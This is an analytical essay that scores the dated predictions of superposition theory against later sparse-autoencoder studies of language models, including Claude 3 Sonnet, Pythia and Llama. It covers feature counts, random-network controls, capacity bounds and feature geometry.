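If it stores the two as opposites, with no bias, it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Suppose their values are a and b, with a the larger. The network returns a − b for the first feature and 0 for the second, so it is off by b on each, and the squared errors add up to 2b². The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, which makes the average cost

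$$p^2\times 2\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{p^2}{3}$$

Overlap gives a lower loss when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7. The loss without overlap divided by the loss with it is 1/p − 3/4, so the advantage of overlap grows without limit as the features get rarer.

The threshold depends on importance too. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than the first feature's importance of 1, the same calculation gives

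$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

For a feature one tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16. The network should represent a minor feature that interferes with an important one only if both are fairly rare.

In a comment included in the first version, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, leaving out biases, and found a third way to store the features. The network can point both in the same direction and return half of their sum for each, so its output doesn't distinguish them. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one and guessing its average, so the threshold stays at 4/7. Training can also lengthen the two opposed directions a little, which slightly reduces the loss from overlap and moves the switch to a slightly higher density.

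In the toy model, the major prediction can be derived by arithmetic. For a real network, the prediction is only that features should overlap more if they become rarer and nothing else changes, with no estimate of how much more.

### Whether anyone has tested the sparsity prediction

The two facts about layers don't really test this prediction, because the authors already knew both and did not know how rare the features in either network were. Sparsity was a free parameter, like the wavelength of sodium light in Worrall's example. Polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in the vision model, but in language models they are already very common in the first MLP layer. The theory fits these contrasting patterns if rare features come late in one network and early in the other. If the first MLP layer had contained few polysemantic neurons, the authors could have said that early features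 in text are simple and common, as they are in images.

InceptionV1 is the better of the two cases and gives the theory a little use-novel support, because there is independent reason to think floppy ears are rarer than edges. The argument about the first MLP layer is weaker, and the authors introduced it with an "if".

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that early layers tend to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features. This finding supports the 2022 claim about early layers, which relied on its authors' own experience, but leaves open whether sparsity explains the pattern.

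Elhage and colleagues listed several open questions, including whether anyone could estimate how rare and how important the features of a real model are. They wrote that these would be the most important properties to know if one took the toy models seriously. They guessed that estimating them would involve training models of various sizes and working backwards from the losses.

About a year later, Bricken and colleagues published histograms of feature density, the share of tokens on which each learned feature is active. One dictionary had a peak near one token in 100,000 and a second group near one in ten million, which they judged to be an artifact of training. Larger dictionaries had rarer features. An SAE's training penalizes activity, and the densities partly reflect how strong the researchers chose to make that penalty, so they aren't an independent measurement of how sparse the model's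 own features are.

Counting in the text itself avoids this problem, and Bricken and colleagues did so in one case. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data. At that density, by the two-feature formula, overlap adds about 1/770 as much loss as dropping a feature. They found a feature for Arabic script but no neuron devoted to it. The closest matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. One would expect this from the theory, along with their results for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, which had no matching neurons either.

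Still, all four are rare kinds of text, and the researchers picked them because they were easy to analyze. A proper test would take common and rare features of similar importance, count how often each appears in the text, and check whether the rare ones share more of their space. These studies therefore leave the major prediction untested in real networks.

### Forecasts about real networks

The most important forecast is that superposition occurs in real networks at all. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it did, and hypothesized that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. One of their arguments was that language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. This makes the forecast plausible, but a model may not need a separate feature for each person, since it could combine features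 for a profession, a country and so on. The forecast is also hard to refute because there is no agreed definition of a feature.

They expected models to make little use of nonlinear representations. To show what one might look like, they squeezed two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

$$t=\frac{\lfloor Zx\rfloor+y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, t is 0.362. Its first decimal digit gives x to one decimal place, and the remaining digits give y. The authors thought models would rarely do this, because the sharp jumps it requires are hard to learn and the model would have to unpack t before computing with x or y in the usual way. They estimated that their example would need more than 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it beat linear compression.

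Other researchers disputed the linear picture before the first cut-off date. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (November 2022) describes the assumption that each feature is a single direction as perhaps its more fundamental difference from the toy models. Evidence for linear features could therefore, in principle, favor one side. But Elhage and colleagues had noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which makes the forecast harder to refute.

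An episode involving the board game Othello shows why that qualification matters. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, describes it in a comment on the current page of Elhage and colleagues' paper. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, had worked with others on a language model trained to predict Othello moves. They tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations using probes, which are small models trained to extract a given property. A probe with a hidden layer could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, but a linear probe could not. This counted against the theory, because a linear probe should be able to read any feature stored as a direction.

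Chris Olah, another author, argued that the model might be using different features. Nanda independently reached the same conclusion and showed that a linear probe does work if it looks for "my color" and "opponent's color" instead of black and white. This was a risky prediction because the evidence at the time pointed the other way. As with Neptune, an adjustment meant to save the theory led to a prediction that could be tested and turned out to be right.

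Its score has to come down somewhat because Nanda's comment is undated and describes an informal prediction after the fact, on a page still dated September 2022. The comment also proposes "different features" without naming them, which could be a reply to almost any failed probe.

Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than ordinary networks. These models divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each input, so neurons for German need not run on French text. The authors reasoned that superposition is useful because an ordinary network runs every neuron even though most features are absent. A mixture-of-experts model already avoids some of that computation, so it has less to gain from superposition. The prediction has a clear direction, but the authors did not say how to measure superposition in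 a real model. Their further suggestion, that superposition explains why these models had not performed better, is an accommodation.

They also expected that designers could remove superposition from real networks, but that performance would drop considerably if the number of neurons stayed the same. A small reduction should barely raise the loss, because training settles where slightly more or slightly less superposition makes almost no difference to it. They described the alternative, leaving the network alone and searching for its features afterwards, as a major engineering challenge because it might require a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

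### What the authors expected to generalize

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that superposition itself and the division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons were likely to generalize beyond the toy model, and that the link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, might generalize too. They called other results "much more uncertain", especially those about geometry and learning dynamics.

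This statement is useful in an audit because it keeps anyone from choosing the successful results afterwards. It is less bold than it looks, because people had already seen both kinds of neuron in real networks. Of the items the authors expected to generalize, only superposition and the tentative link to adversarial examples went beyond what was already known.

The geometric results included the pairs and pentagons, and patterns in how the toy network arranged features that tend to occur together. The network put these features at right angles if it could, side by side if it couldn't, and merged them when space ran out. It tended to place features that never occur together opposite each other. The authors wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their model. If real features turn out to be arranged differently, that counts less against the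 theory than it would have after a confident forecast. For the same reason, the authors can't claim full credit if some of the geometry does appear.

In the toy model, features jumped from one arrangement to another during training, and the loss dropped when they did. This led the authors to suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models also consist of many small jumps.

### Questions they left open

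Elhage and colleagues asked whether superposition would disappear with enough scale, stay a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase. They did not choose, so none of the three outcomes can count as a successful prediction. In a footnote, however, they argued that any given feature should eventually get its own neuron as models grow, provided some features matter more than others. Arbitrarily large models could still hold many features in superposition. The claim can be tested by following one feature through models of increasing size, though they gave no size at which the change should happen.

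They also asked how many features to expect in superposition. Their partial answer used a result from compressed sensing. For n features of density p in m dimensions, it says roughly that

$$m\ \geq\ c\,n\,p\log(1/p)$$

for some constant c that they did not determine. At a fixed density, then, the number of features a network can recover grows only in proportion to its dimensions, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Without c, the formula can't say how many features a particular layer holds. It can say how the limit changes with sparsity. When features go from one input in a hundred to one in a thousand, the ceiling on their number rises by a factor of about 6.7. To compare this with a real network, one would again need to know how sparse its features are.

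### What the October 2023 paper added

By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had results from a one-layer language model, and the question for the second cut-off was whether SAEs would work on the largest models. They were "quite hopeful" but wrote mostly about the cost. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large, the encoder and decoder would each need about 10 billion weights, 20 billion in total. Because many features are rare, the SAE might also have to be trained on a substantial fraction of the language model's training data. They thought training the SAE could cost more than training the original model.

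They also wrote that there was "enormous uncertainty" about how dictionary learning scales. They did not know whether the dictionary should stay the same multiple of the layer's size as models grow, or how much more data it would need, and said the answers would determine whether the approach could reach the largest models. They therefore forecast that SAEs would probably work if someone could solve the engineering problem. Success in a production model would confirm this forecast, but failure might show only that the SAE or the budget was too small.

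Towards Monosemanticity also made claims about what larger dictionaries would show. It conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of that set. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems. But the paper also allowed that some features might be continuous families, which it called feature manifolds, and that there might be no correct number of features to find. Together, these possibilities allow for features that stop splitting at some dictionary size and for features that keep splitting, so continued splitting in a larger model would be weak evidence for the theory.

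The researchers had changed their minds about removing superposition by design. After trying to train networks with very sparse activations, they concluded that this approach could not produce a fully monosemantic language model.

### The dated list

In the table, "known fact" means the authors already knew the result, and "hedged" means they doubted whether it would carry over to real networks. A "revision" is a claim they made after their own results changed their view.

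| Claim | Date | Kind | How definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons exist | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Clear |
| Clean and polysemantic neurons share layers | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Clear, but easy to satisfy |
| Polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1 | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Depends on unmeasured sparsity |
| Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Depends on unmeasured sparsity |
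| Superposition increases as features get rarer | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Direction only |
| Real networks represent more features than they have dimensions | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Weak, with no agreed definition of a feature |
| Models make little use of nonlinear representations | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Weak, since one can redefine the features |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Clear direction, no measure |
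| Designers can remove superposition, at a large cost in performance | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Fairly clear, no figure |
| A small reduction in superposition costs almost nothing | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Fairly clear |
| Finding the features afterwards may take a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Rough size, with a "perhaps" |
| Any given feature gets its own neuron in a large enough model | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Testable, but no size given |
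| Superposition contributes to adversarial examples | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Direction only |
| Features form regular geometric arrangements | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Precise in the toy model only |
| Smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Moderate |
| Whether superposition fades with scale | Sept. 2022 | Open question | No answer proposed |
| Features with similar effects on the output have similar directions | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Fairly clear |
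| Larger dictionaries split features towards an ideal set | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Weak, since the authors also allowed for endless splitting |
| Sparse activations cannot make a language model fully monosemantic | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Clear |
| SAEs or similar methods will work on the largest models | Oct. 2023 | Forecast | Moderate, with cost and dictionary size left open |

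## Checking the claim that models hold more features than dimensions

The most important forecast on the 2022 list is that real networks represent more features than they have dimensions. On the loosest reading, this is true of almost any language model before training starts. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, represents each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a vector of 4,096 numbers. If being a particular token counts as a feature, the model has nearly eight times as many features as dimensions, even with random weights. To test the forecast properly, researchers have to look for features that training produced.

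The theory would be in doubt if nobody could tell which inputs activate the directions an SAE finds, if changing those directions had no sensible effect on the model's output, or if a second attempt found quite different ones. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model checked all three. Its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet concentrated on the first two.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. They set aside 168 features that never became active in 100 million examples and another 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million, which left 3,636.

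Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Because a polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to a single thing at its strongest activations, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and took examples from all of them. A high score required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the inputs and the tokens the feature or neuron made more likely. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it.

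This was slow work, so the team also used Claude to write explanations of features and then predict from each explanation where the feature would be active in new text. Claude did this much better for features than for neurons. It also judged which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Arabic script is rare in the training data, but it made up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The effects on the model's output are a more independent check, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them. When the researchers subtracted the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held a feature at a high value, the model wrote text that matched their interpretation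 of it.

To test whether the features would recur, the researchers trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights. They matched each feature in the first model to the feature in the second whose activity correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The comparison slightly favors the features, since each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron had only 512. Still, the median implies that about 1,800 features had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.72, more than three times the number of neurons. The method did not guarantee this result, but several features could share a partner, and some of the agreement may come from the text itself because both models learned from the same data.

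### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead (never active in ten million tokens) | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

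For all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well a few features' descriptions fitted the text that activated them. Nearly all the text that produced the strongest activations fitted, and text that produced weaker ones fitted less well. When the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were again easier to explain. They also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled, no earlier neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

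The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code made Sonnet report an error in a correct program, and lowering it on a faulty program made Sonnet give the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they raised a feature that was active on functions that add numbers, Sonnet said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

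The researchers worked out what each feature meant from the inputs that activated it, then changed it in contexts where it was inactive. An arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to pass this test. But they chose the examples by hand, so we don't know how many of the millions of features would give equally good results. Features could also pass this test in a model with fewer features than dimensions, so these experiments are better evidence that features are directions than that features outnumber dimensions.

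### Counting features that recur

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, treats the millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition, since the model has far fewer dimensions. But the researchers who extracted the features chose the dictionary sizes, so the count isn't evidence for or against superposition. High interpretability scores don't change this, because Cunningham and colleagues found them even in dictionaries with fewer features than the model had dimensions.

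The number of features that two separately trained SAEs both find is more useful, because it could have turned out smaller than the number of dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This is a serious objection to treating any one SAE's features as such a list. But the shared 30% is still about 39,000 features, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of the vectors that pass between the model's layers.

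The features that don't recur may also matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Some of them came from a small group of dimensions that every SAE found but split into different features. An SAE can therefore return several features where the model has one structure with a few dimensions, which is a reason to leave the unstable ones out of the count.

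Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) made a stricter comparison in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, some with no datasets in common, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. (Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.) Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched one to one. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, at most 15% matched.

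They also did a stricter count of only the pairs in which neither direction had any other match, which excludes sets of near-copies. This left 25% to 57%, or about 4,100 to 9,300 directions. The lower figure barely reaches the dimension of the larger model, and the upper one is more than twice that dimension. This is probably the best evidence for the existence claim, although it comes from models that produce embeddings rather than text. It still needs a comparison with randomly initialized models, because recurring directions could come from patterns in the text that even an untrained network would preserve.

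### What random networks have in common with trained ones

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their one-layer model, where training made a visible difference. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Most of the others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of broad categories such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

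The difference was harder to measure in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to versions of each with random weights. They also ran a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

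A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were those where the feature was active. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored worse, which agrees with the 2023 result.

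Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already contain the structure that SAEs find. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where z is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zero, and the columns of D are the feature directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions but leaves the sparse list z unchanged. An SAE could therefore find interpretable features after the layer even if the layer has learned nothing. In simulations, random networks with a nonlinearity sometimes made their inputs look sparser.

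However, the features of random and trained models differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider variety in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The researchers object only to using average interpretability scores as proof, and say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. The likelihood ratio for those scores is little more than 1, at least in larger models.

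A related control randomizes the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations. A version that allowed small adjustments to random decoder directions did about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. At detecting concepts with five features at a time, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% behind ordinary SAEs. So good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are the model's own. The interventions on Claude 3 Sonnet are less vulnerable to this objection, because changing particular features produced the effects that their interpretations implied.

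### Residual error and practical usefulness

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions 21% as much as setting them all to zero. With their largest dictionary, which had 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%.

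The remainder could have several causes. Templeton and colleagues thought Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than they had found. For example, Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They also noted that the sparsity penalty makes SAEs underestimate the strength of active features, which adds error even when no feature is missing. But part of the remainder may not be a sparse sum of directions, in which case the theory would be incomplete. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

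Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", so the missing boroughs are not clear evidence of missing features either.

Researchers have also asked whether SAE features are useful in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than probes that used SAE features, and the team decided to put less effort into SAEs. The result is weaker evidence against superposition than against SAEs, because a model could have more features than dimensions even if an SAE recovered them badly.

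The work on Claude 3 Sonnet partly supports the use of SAEs. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the difference in activations between examples with and without a concept, using only one or a few examples. They could not interpret these probes, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model, even where the SAE features worked. They stressed that this applied only to probes made from very few examples. SAEs may therefore help most when researchers have little labeled data or don't know what to look for. The DeepMind team, by contrast, knew what it wanted to detect and had data to train on.

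### How many features a layer could hold

The claim that models hold more features than dimensions would be doubtful if a layer had no room for so many features. Elhage and colleagues used a compressed sensing formula in which the number of dimensions needed is proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ when k of n features are active at once. But that formula allows a complicated procedure for recovering the features, while the next layer of a network mostly has to recover them with weighted sums.

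Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the cost of requiring every feature to be readable in this simple way. If each pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together add less than ε of interference to any reading. The smaller the permitted overlap, the more dimensions are needed. Garg and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to

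$$k^2\log n$$

is enough for every possible combination of k features, and that no arrangement can do much better. A layer can still hold exponentially many features for its size, but the price of having more of them active at once is much higher than in ordinary compressed sensing. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the reading step hardly helps.

Networks may not have to cope with the worst combinations, however. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked how many dimensions are enough for a typical one. For random feature directions and no other noise, the answer is

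$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

where m is the number of dimensions, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the probability of exceeding it. Take a million features with ten active at once, an error of up to half the strength of a fully active feature, and a failure rate of 1%. The formula gives about 1,500 dimensions. For a billion features it gives only about 2,100. But with 300 of a million features active, close to the upper limit reported for Claude 3 Sonnet, it gives about 46,000.

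This shows that the number of features active at once limits a layer far more than the total number does. It doesn't show that Sonnet has too little room, because the formula gives a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one, and it allows for all 300 features being fully active, when many are probably weak. Vompa adds that a transformer could use several layers to read features that a standard SAE, with its single step, would miss. If so, better SAEs should find features that current ones can't, so this explanation for some of the unexplained variance is testable.

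Guha estimated how many directions could fit in particular models, using the similarities between a model's token vectors as a guide to how much its directions can overlap. The estimate for Llama 2 7B was about 40 million, but this number is very uncertain. Guha fitted two formulas to sets of at most 32,000 vectors. Both fitted almost perfectly, but the simpler one gives about 2.2 billion directions for the same model. The method also sets a maximum overlap for all pairs that some pairs of tokens already exceed. Guha notes that the result is a limit on how many directions could fit, not a count of what the model has learned.

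The 2026 results remove a possible objection to the existence claim but add little support for it, because almost any estimate would have left room for more features than dimensions.

### Scoring the claim

The forecast was written down three months before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, early enough to count as a prediction. It is not as definite as it could be, and the evidence supports some parts of it better than others.

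The ratio is well above 1 for the part of the claim about features being directions the model uses. Changing a feature alters the model's answers in the way its interpretation implies, which we wouldn't expect if SAEs only picked up patterns in the text. The ratio would be higher if Yun and colleagues had not already found meaningful directions in BERT in 2021.

The part about numbers has weaker support. More directions recur across separately trained SAEs than there are dimensions, which we would not obviously expect if the model had few features. But an SAE might split a smaller number of true features into pieces, consistently enough that the same pieces recur. Peng and colleagues' strictest count rules out pieces with very similar directions but not more distinct ones. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for this part, and it would rise if the same count were much lower on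 a randomized copy of the model.

### Features nobody had forecast

Some striking findings about Claude 3 Sonnet do not appear in the forecasts of 2022 or 2023. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, in each of several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The feature for code errors responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Other features responded to inner conflict, or to both security flaws in code and discussions of them.

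The theory of superposition describes how a network stores features and predicts little about which features it will have. A model without superposition could also have a multilingual feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so these findings have a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that superposition exists. They are more useful as evidence against the suggestion that SAEs find only what they would find in a random network, because a feature that responds to the same bridge in Greek, Korean and a photograph is not responding to one or two tokens.

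Templeton and colleagues also found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to include it. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they asked Sonnet to explain the five most active features, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically picked out the concept. The frequency at which a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this was a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

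Bricken and colleagues had already seen rarer features in larger dictionaries, but neither they nor Elhage and colleagues had stated this relation. Most of it follows from sparse coding alone. Suppose feature i occurs with frequency $p_i$, and having it in the dictionary reduces the SAE's error by $g_i$ each time it occurs. Its average benefit is then $p_ig_i$. The best dictionary of N features contains the N with the largest average benefits. If the reductions are all about the same size, these are the N most common features.

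How quickly the threshold falls depends on how common the features are. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law, by which the frequency of the item at rank r is roughly c/r for a constant c. The rarest feature in a dictionary of N features then has a frequency of about c/N, so a dictionary ten times as large should reach concepts that are ten times rarer. Their results are close to this, since the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided when they rescaled them by the number of live features. The argument doesn't explain why the threshold is so close to 1/N, since that depends on c and on how much each feature reduces the error.

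This derivation doesn't require features to outnumber dimensions or to overlap. An SAE trained on a model with enough dimensions to give each feature its own should show the same pattern, so the frequency link isn't evidence for superposition in particular.

Peng and colleagues later proved a more careful version. They assumed that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and showed that an SAE with N features will recover feature i whenever

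$$p_i \geq C\,T(N)$$

where T(N) is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below N, and C is a constant. In other words, the SAE is sure to find a feature that is common enough compared with everything it has to leave out. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of features that grows only with the square root of N, and under Zipf's law itself it may cover none. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the proof guarantees.

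The proof appeared in October 2026, more than two years after the measurement, so it did not predict the measured relation. But the proof doesn't use that relation, so the relation can count as use-novel support for the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept has to be common in the SAEs' training data or in Sonnet's for an SAE to find a feature for it, because the two datasets were very similar. The derivation from sparse coding implies that the SAE's data should matter even if the model stays the same. One could test this by training a small SAE on text full of references to an obscure chemical element and seeing whether it finds a feature for that element.

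Templeton and colleagues also extrapolated the relation and expected to need a dictionary with about a billion live features to find one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Unlike most of the forecasts from 2022, this one includes a number that a larger experiment could prove wrong.

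## Checking the claims about how features are arranged

When a model holds more features than dimensions, the features' directions could be spread evenly, bunched together or arranged in some other way. The toy model's most precise results were about this arrangement, but they were also among the results its authors trusted least.

### The regular shapes of the toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained the toy model on 400 features of equal importance and sparsity, with only 30 dimensions to hold them. To see how the network divided up the space, they calculated a dimensionality for each feature:

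$$D_i=\frac{W_i\cdot W_i}{(a_i\cdot W_1)^2+(a_i\cdot W_2)^2+\dots+(a_i\cdot W_n)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the denominator measures how much all n features, including i, point along that direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each member of an opposed pair scores 1/2, and a feature the network does not represent scores 0.

The scores could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

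| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposed pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. With 30 dimensions, that means the network stored about 60 of the 400 features and dropped the rest. It also formed larger arrangements from small shapes at right angles to one another, so that a feature interfered only with others in its own shape.

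The fractions follow from arithmetic. Suppose k features of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, so that their squared projections onto any direction add to the same total, λ. Adding these totals over d perpendicular directions gives λd = k, and each feature's dimensionality is 1/λ = d/k. In a comment on the paper's page in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, used a related argument to explain why the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, proved that when the toy model uses its full capacity, each feature settles into a single evenly filled subspace, and they classified all the shapes found earlier. Both arguments explain known results. The method in *Spectral Superposition* applies to any weight matrix, but the classification adds no evidence about real networks.

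Elhage and colleagues had doubts about real networks because regular shapes need features that are all alike, and they expected real features to differ in importance, sparsity and which other features they occur with. They wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of such uneven features, but they hoped to treat the resulting arrangements as distortions of the regular shapes. In one experiment, they took five features arranged in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The other four moved towards it, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon abruptly changed into two opposed pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

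The tendencies already described for features that occur together came from similarly small experiments. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles to each other. With three pairs, it arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. When the features were active more than about a quarter of the time, it merged each pair into a single direction.

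The tendency toward right angles was strong. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, although the two sets together were in superposition. Elhage and colleagues noted that if this held in real networks, researchers could study a narrow kind of text as if its features didn't overlap. This is the most usable forecast in their work on geometry, and it implies that features that occur together should have nearly perpendicular directions unless the network has too few dimensions.

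### What the one-layer model showed

Bricken and colleagues began their 2023 study with a picture they had drawn from the toy model, isotropic superposition, in which features are discrete, one-dimensional and evenly spaced. They concluded from the study that this picture "was missing something crucial".

Their main reason was that related features clustered. They pooled the directions from dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features and mapped them onto a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbors together. Features for base64 and for Arabic script each formed a tight group, and many other specific contexts had their own groups.

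Bricken and colleagues called it feature splitting when a single feature, such as the one for base64, was replaced by several in a larger dictionary. Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text.

The digit feature made another digit less likely as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighboring digits into one token. The SAE learns only from activations, so in separating out this feature it had found a distinction that the model uses in its predictions.

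Splitting also explained two oddities in the dictionaries. First, small dictionaries had features that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, which seemed a waste of the model's neurons. Larger dictionaries replaced such a feature with many, each for "P" in a different context. Second, some dictionaries had several features for what looked like one context. The researchers already knew about both oddities, so this is accommodation, though one idea explained both.

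Features could merge as well as split between one dictionary and the next, so the process did not follow a neat tree. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had not expected to find such features.

### Clusters the SAE could make by itself

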